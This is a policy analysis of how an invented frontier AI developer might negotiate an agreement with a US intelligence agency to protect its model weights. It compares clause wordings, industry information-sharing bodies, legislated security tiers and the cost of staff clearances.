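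Meta was alone when the White House publicly pressed it in June 2026 to join the model reviews, Hale reported. But in September, six companies signed the same four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. This is fairly good evidence that the government will accept common terms. However, the commitment covers audits and internal controls, which are easier to agree on than limits on an intelligence agency.

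A common standard takes time to write, and if it is a bad one, every developer is stuck with it. RUSI suggests starting with minimum disclosure rules and shared definitions of access, and leaving formal standards for later. The companies would also need advice on competition law, because rivals can usually agree on security practices but not on the prices they charge the government.

The other reason to want common rules is that strict security can put a developer behind its rivals. If stricter rules slow Larkfield's research by 15%, it loses about eight weeks of progress over a year. If its American rivals accept the same rules, Larkfield keeps its place among them, although foreign developers still gain on them all. Without common rules, customers and investors may move to a less careful company, which is a poor result for a government that wants to keep weights safe.

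Until a standard exists, Larkfield can ask for two terms that partly replace it. One would delay the most expensive measures until named rivals adopt them or the agency reports a specific threat. The other would give Larkfield any better terms that the agency later grants a rival. Since the rivals' agreements may be secret, an official outside the agency would have to confirm that the agency keeps this promise.

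### The wording of an agreement

The wordings below are invented. The weak ones sound cooperative but leave most decisions to the agency or to Larkfield's managers.

| Clause | Weak wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Help requested | The parties will cooperate to improve security. | The agency will pass on any specific, credible warning of a plan to steal Larkfield's weights within 24 hours, with a version that uncleared engineers can read. |
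| Data | The agency may keep and share Larkfield's information for any lawful government purpose. | The agency may use Larkfield's data only to stop attacks and catch attackers. It will delete the data after 180 days and name every office that receives it. |
| Espionage | The agency will act within its legal authorities. | Nobody who breaks into networks for the agency may see information about Larkfield's defences. The agency will report every weakness it finds in them within seven days. |
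| Copies and keys | The agency may hold such copies as its mission requires. | Larkfield keeps all weights and encryption keys. Any copy for government use needs a separate contract. |
| Non-citizen staff | Larkfield will reserve sensitive work for suitable persons. | Clearance rules apply only to government secrets. Larkfield decides who handles weights, and anyone who fails a government check may ask for a review. |
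| Board | Managers will inform directors as appropriate. | The full board approves the unclassified text and hears of each new request within ten days. Two cleared directors read any secret part. |
| Disputes | The parties will settle disagreements by consultation. | A cleared arbitrator accepted by both sides decides within 30 days. Meanwhile Larkfield may suspend the disputed access, and warnings continue. |
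| Expiry and exit | The agreement lasts until both sides agree to end it. | The agreement ends after a year unless both sides renew it. Either may leave on 30 days' notice. The agency then deletes Larkfield's data and sends urgent warnings for six more months. |

Intelligence officers would object to the deadline for warnings, because a quick warning can reveal an informant. But American intelligence agencies already have a duty to warn people if they learn of a plan to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them, with exceptions that protect sources. Larkfield could ask for the same duty, with the same exceptions, for plans to steal its weights. It should also list the help it does not want, so that a request for threat reports does not grow into a general review of its research.

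Investigators would resist the limits on data because they may need old logs to recognise a patient attacker, and government lawyers would object because federal law requires agencies to keep many of their records. Larkfield could compromise by storing the logs itself and letting officials search them on its premises. The clause also matters because Larkfield cannot rely on the general law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some lawsuits over sharing threat information and restricts how agencies use it. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026) reported in mid-November that the law was close to expiring. If it expired, a contract could replace the limits on the agency, but it could not stop a customer from suing Larkfield for handing over logs.

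The NSA would probably dislike the espionage clause most, because it sees combining attack and defence as its strength. Larkfield can offer an exception that concedes little. The agency's hackers may use information in the logs about the attackers, such as the servers they operate from, but not information about Larkfield. Privacy groups might object that outsiders could never check whether the agency complies. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, already accuses NSPM-11 of paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

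The Pentagon would object to Larkfield holding the keys to any model that soldiers rely on, because NSPM-11 says that no supplier should be able to disable one. That is a reason to leave government copies of the weights out of the security agreement. The government can warn Larkfield about spies without having a copy. If the Navy wants one, the two sides can negotiate over the keys in the sales contract, where Larkfield can refuse the terms without losing the warnings.

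Counterintelligence officials and lawmakers worried about China may find the clause on non-citizens too generous. But many citizens also have relatives abroad, and checking each person addresses that risk better than a rule based on citizenship. The clause has a serious gap, because an intelligence agency cannot bind the Commerce Department, which could still issue another order like the one in June. Larkfield can at least ask the agency to promise not to use the staff list to propose such an order.

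The agency may not want the full board to know, especially if a foreign investor chose one of the directors. Larkfield's managers may also prefer to decide quickly and quietly. Yahoo's experience is a good argument against letting them do so. Reuters reported in 2016 that Yahoo had secretly scanned customers' incoming email for US intelligence, and that its security team, which didn't know about the programme, at first thought hackers had installed the software. Yahoo called the report misleading. If the report is right, keeping the programme secret from the security team wasted that team's time.

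Government lawyers would resist an outside arbitrator. Federal agencies can agree to binding arbitration but seldom do, and American courts are more likely to award money for a broken government contract than to order an agency to perform it. Money would be a poor remedy for a leaked map of Larkfield's defences, so the right to suspend access at once is more useful than the right to sue. Suspending access would not help with decisions outside the agreement, such as whether a model has crossed the NSA's secret threshold for hacking ability. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complaining that "you can't see or contest" this classified test.

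An agency that has spent a year learning how Larkfield works will dislike a 30-day exit and may hesitate to invest much in a partner that can leave so easily. Larkfield could fairly concede a longer notice period if it can still suspend access in the meantime. It has more reason to insist on the promise of six more months of urgent warnings, because that promise removes the main fear that would keep Larkfield in a bad agreement.

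Officials cannot easily dismiss these limits as unreasonable, since the White House order of June 2 already accepts similar ones on early access to models. RUSI wants access to be time-limited and restricted to the people who need it and the data the task requires, and notes that security professionals have worked by such principles for decades. A negotiator can test any new request against these principles by asking what the agency could not do with less access.

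### A civilian agency as the contact

Larkfield could deal mainly with an agency that does no spying. CAISI is already the industry's main contact, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*, but its work centres on testing models. CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, is closer to what Larkfield needs.

*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal by the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation for the government to make AI the 17th critical infrastructure sector, alongside others such as energy and banking, and put CISA in charge of protecting it. The sector would include model weights, chips and data centres. Companies could then get services, often free, such as help after a break-in, security software and tailored threat intelligence. Terrence Kelly and Jessica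 Maksimov, who wrote the proposal, argue that one attack on AI systems could spread to several other sectors, and that CISA has the right experience because it already manages eight sectors.

Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told Johnson that frontier models will probably get such protection one day, perhaps within an existing sector. But he expected a fight over who leads, and other industries, including space and cloud computing, have asked for the same status. CISA's standing is also weak. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) found that public discussion of the new task force had left CISA out. CISA also still has to get its secret intelligence from the NSA and others, so a civilian contact gives Larkfield a buffer but not an independent source of warnings.

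### An industry body

Developers can also warn one another. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement under which members exchange information about flaws in models, attempts to break in, and dangerous abilities they discover in their models. Its *Progress Update* says that members have shared all three kinds of information and used what they received to improve their security. It adds that the arrangement protects trade secrets and complies with competition law. The Forum is describing its own work and gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how much the members share or how quickly.

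Other industries have gone further. In May 2026 eight large American communications companies, including AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, set up a joint centre for sharing threat information (McCann, *US Comms Giants Unite for New Cyber Initiative*, 2026). These companies compete for the same customers, so rivalry need not prevent such a body. The US government has wanted an equivalent for AI since 2025, but in February it was still the subject of "ongoing policy dialogue" and had no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

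An industry body is well suited to countering distillation, because a reseller that one developer bans can move to another the same day. It could also make Larkfield's contact with the government less direct by combining several companies' reports and removing their names before an agency sees them. However, it has no spies and cannot punish members that receive warnings without sharing their own. Companies may also hesitate to tell rivals about an embarrassing break-in. Hersman (2026) argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* for an AI threat fusion centre. Such centres normally combine intelligence from several organisations, which could supply the secret information an industry body lacks but would again raise the question of what the agencies keep.

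### A security standard set by law

A law would remove the problem of going first, because every frontier developer would have to follow it. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) proposes three tiers of regulation. Low-risk models would stay almost unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to evaluate their safety and keep weights and new methods secret. The top tier would require government-audited data centres, federal clearances for staff and a new classification system that treats models as state secrets. Arnold presents the cost as a shared investment, with federal partnerships that strengthen the leading companies financially.

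His main argument is that secure data centres take years to build while models improve within months, so acting only after an obvious theft would be too late. This argument is persuasive about buildings and chips. His evidence that China probably already has access to important weights is weaker, since it comes from the same Gladstone AI report that Mahmood relied on. Opponents reply that developers already have strong reasons to guard their property and that regulation would slow American companies. The first point overlooks the harm that a theft does to people outside the company.

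Arnold's top tier would also impose by law many of the terms Larkfield would try to keep out of a contract. If Larkfield's weights became state secrets, officials could decide which researchers may work with them and what those researchers may publish. A law could instead limit copying, require tests and leave staffing to the developer. Larkfield has good reason to support such a law, even a demanding one.

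*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests a different way to enforce the rules, which is to let only developers that accept oversight gather the number of advanced chips that frontier training requires. Being denied those chips is a stronger penalty than a fine, but this approach would also give the government power over whether a company can train models at all.

### A government-led project

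The same paper examines a project that the United States would lead with its allies and private companies. Frontier training would move to a few sites with extensive security. The partners would begin with a pilot, increase investment as they learned from it, and later absorb the remaining projects. The paper argues that a joint project could be more legitimate, secure and peaceful, and less open to misuse, than one run by large companies or a single state.

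Concentrating development in a single project would help with some of the weaknesses of private security. Staff would have government protection, and the project could slow down for safety without losing to a domestic rival. However, every valuable secret would be in the same few places. The Manhattan Project had army guards, censorship and isolated laboratories, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed designs of the atomic bomb. A single project would also face less outside criticism, and whoever controlled it would have great power over everyone else.

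The financial argument looks weaker than it did when the paper appeared in 2024. The paper predicted that only the richest companies and states would be able to afford frontier training, but developers have since announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Even Arnold, who wants much stricter security, thinks a full Manhattan Project may not be necessary. The paper also says that building the institutions it describes may take years or decades, so a government-led project would not help a developer that needs to protect a model now.

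Partial public ownership could come sooner. RUSI reports that Trump and other officials have favoured taking stakes in AI companies, after the government's deal for 10% of the chip maker Intel. A stake would give the government a financial reason to protect Larkfield's weights. It could also give officials influence over the company's other decisions, so Larkfield should not accept a government stake as part of a security agreement.

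### A worked example with 300 people who can reach the weights

Suppose that Larkfield, the invented developer, employs 2,000 people. Of these, 300 can access systems that hold weights, and 90 of the 300 are not US citizens. Larkfield is considering three arrangements: exchanging unclassified threat information with an agency, obtaining security clearances for a separate team of ten security staff and managers, or obtaining them for that team and the 300 people with access.

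The table uses the average times given earlier, which are about 268 days for the company and its key managers to get clearances and 243 days for an employee's Top Secret clearance. It assumes that other employees can apply only once the company has its clearance, so the total is 511 days, or about 17 months. It also applies the general 98% approval rate to the 210 citizens with access, so about four of them would not be approved.

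| | Threat sharing only | Ten cleared staff | Everyone with access cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who apply for clearance | 0 | 10 | 220 |
| People who lose access to weights | 0 | 0 | About 94 |
| Wait for the first secret warning | No secret warnings | About 9 months | About 9 months |
| Average wait for the last group | None | About 17 months | About 17 months |
| People with access whom the government has not investigated | 300 | 300 | 0 |
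| Main risk left | Larkfield misses secret warnings and may employ a spy | Larkfield may employ a spy | Larkfield loses experienced staff, and cleared people can still turn |

Larkfield would lose nearly a third of the people who work with its weights if it required them all to have clearances. If only 90% of the citizens passed, which is possible for a group with many relatives abroad, the loss would rise to 111 people. Larkfield would also have to let people keep working while they waited for clearance, or it could not run its models. Since free models catch up in less than a year, clearances that take 17 months would do little to protect its current model, though they might protect the next one.

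An example with invented probabilities shows how much the result depends on the quality of the checks. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of stealing the weights for a foreign service, independently of the others. With 300 people, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1,999/2,000)³⁰⁰, or about 14% a year. If a clearance halves each person's risk, the chance falls to about 5% with the 206 people left after full clearance. Nearly half of that reduction comes from having fewer people with access.

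Larkfield could get much of this without clearances. If it limited access to 170 people, the total of RAND's suggested limits for SL3, the risk would fall to about 8%. Government name checks that removed another quarter of each person's risk would bring it to about 6%. With this limit, 130 people would lose access, more than with full clearance, but Larkfield could choose those who need it least and restore their access within a day. If clearances stopped nine spies in ten, clearing everyone would reduce the risk to 1% and the argument for it would be much stronger, but nobody publishes the share of spies that clearances stop.

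On present evidence, Larkfield should start sharing threat information and apply for the ten clearances now, and cut access while it waits for them. None of these measures replaces the technical limits on copying, because a hacker can use an employee's account without the employee's help.

### Signs that an agreement is failing

An early sign of a poor agreement is that the agency's requests increase while its warnings do not. Larkfield should record both every quarter, along with what it did with each warning. A year without warnings may only mean that the agency saw no threat, so Larkfield should also test the arrangement. The agency could send a dummy warning without notice, and both sides could time how long it takes to reach an engineer who can act on it. A delay of two weeks would mean that the agreement gives the weights little protection.

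The content of an agency's requests matters more than their number. An agency that asks which supplier repaired a server is probably investigating a threat. If it asks about launch dates, research plans or a customer in another country, it now has another purpose. It is also a bad sign if the agency requests a whole file when a single answer would do, or makes requests by telephone that it won't put in writing.

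Larkfield can also check how its data is handled. It could include a decoy server's address in the network plan it gives the agency and use that address nowhere else. A connection to that server would suggest that the plan had leaked or that someone was using it to explore Larkfield's network. Larkfield should complain the first time a deletion certificate is late. If an official whose office was not on the list of recipients mentions something from Larkfield's logs, Larkfield should suspend access that day.

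Some warning signs appear inside the company. Directors learn about a new commitment from a newspaper, or foreign engineers are moved off projects and nobody takes responsibility for the decision. Security staff may stop reporting small incidents because each report brings a week of questions. Managers may avoid disagreeing publicly with the government in case they lose the briefings, even though no official has mentioned them. Larkfield should then ask its security team to plan for six months without the agency's help. If the team cannot produce a workable plan, Larkfield is too dependent to negotiate the next renewal freely and should rebuild its own defences before it signs.
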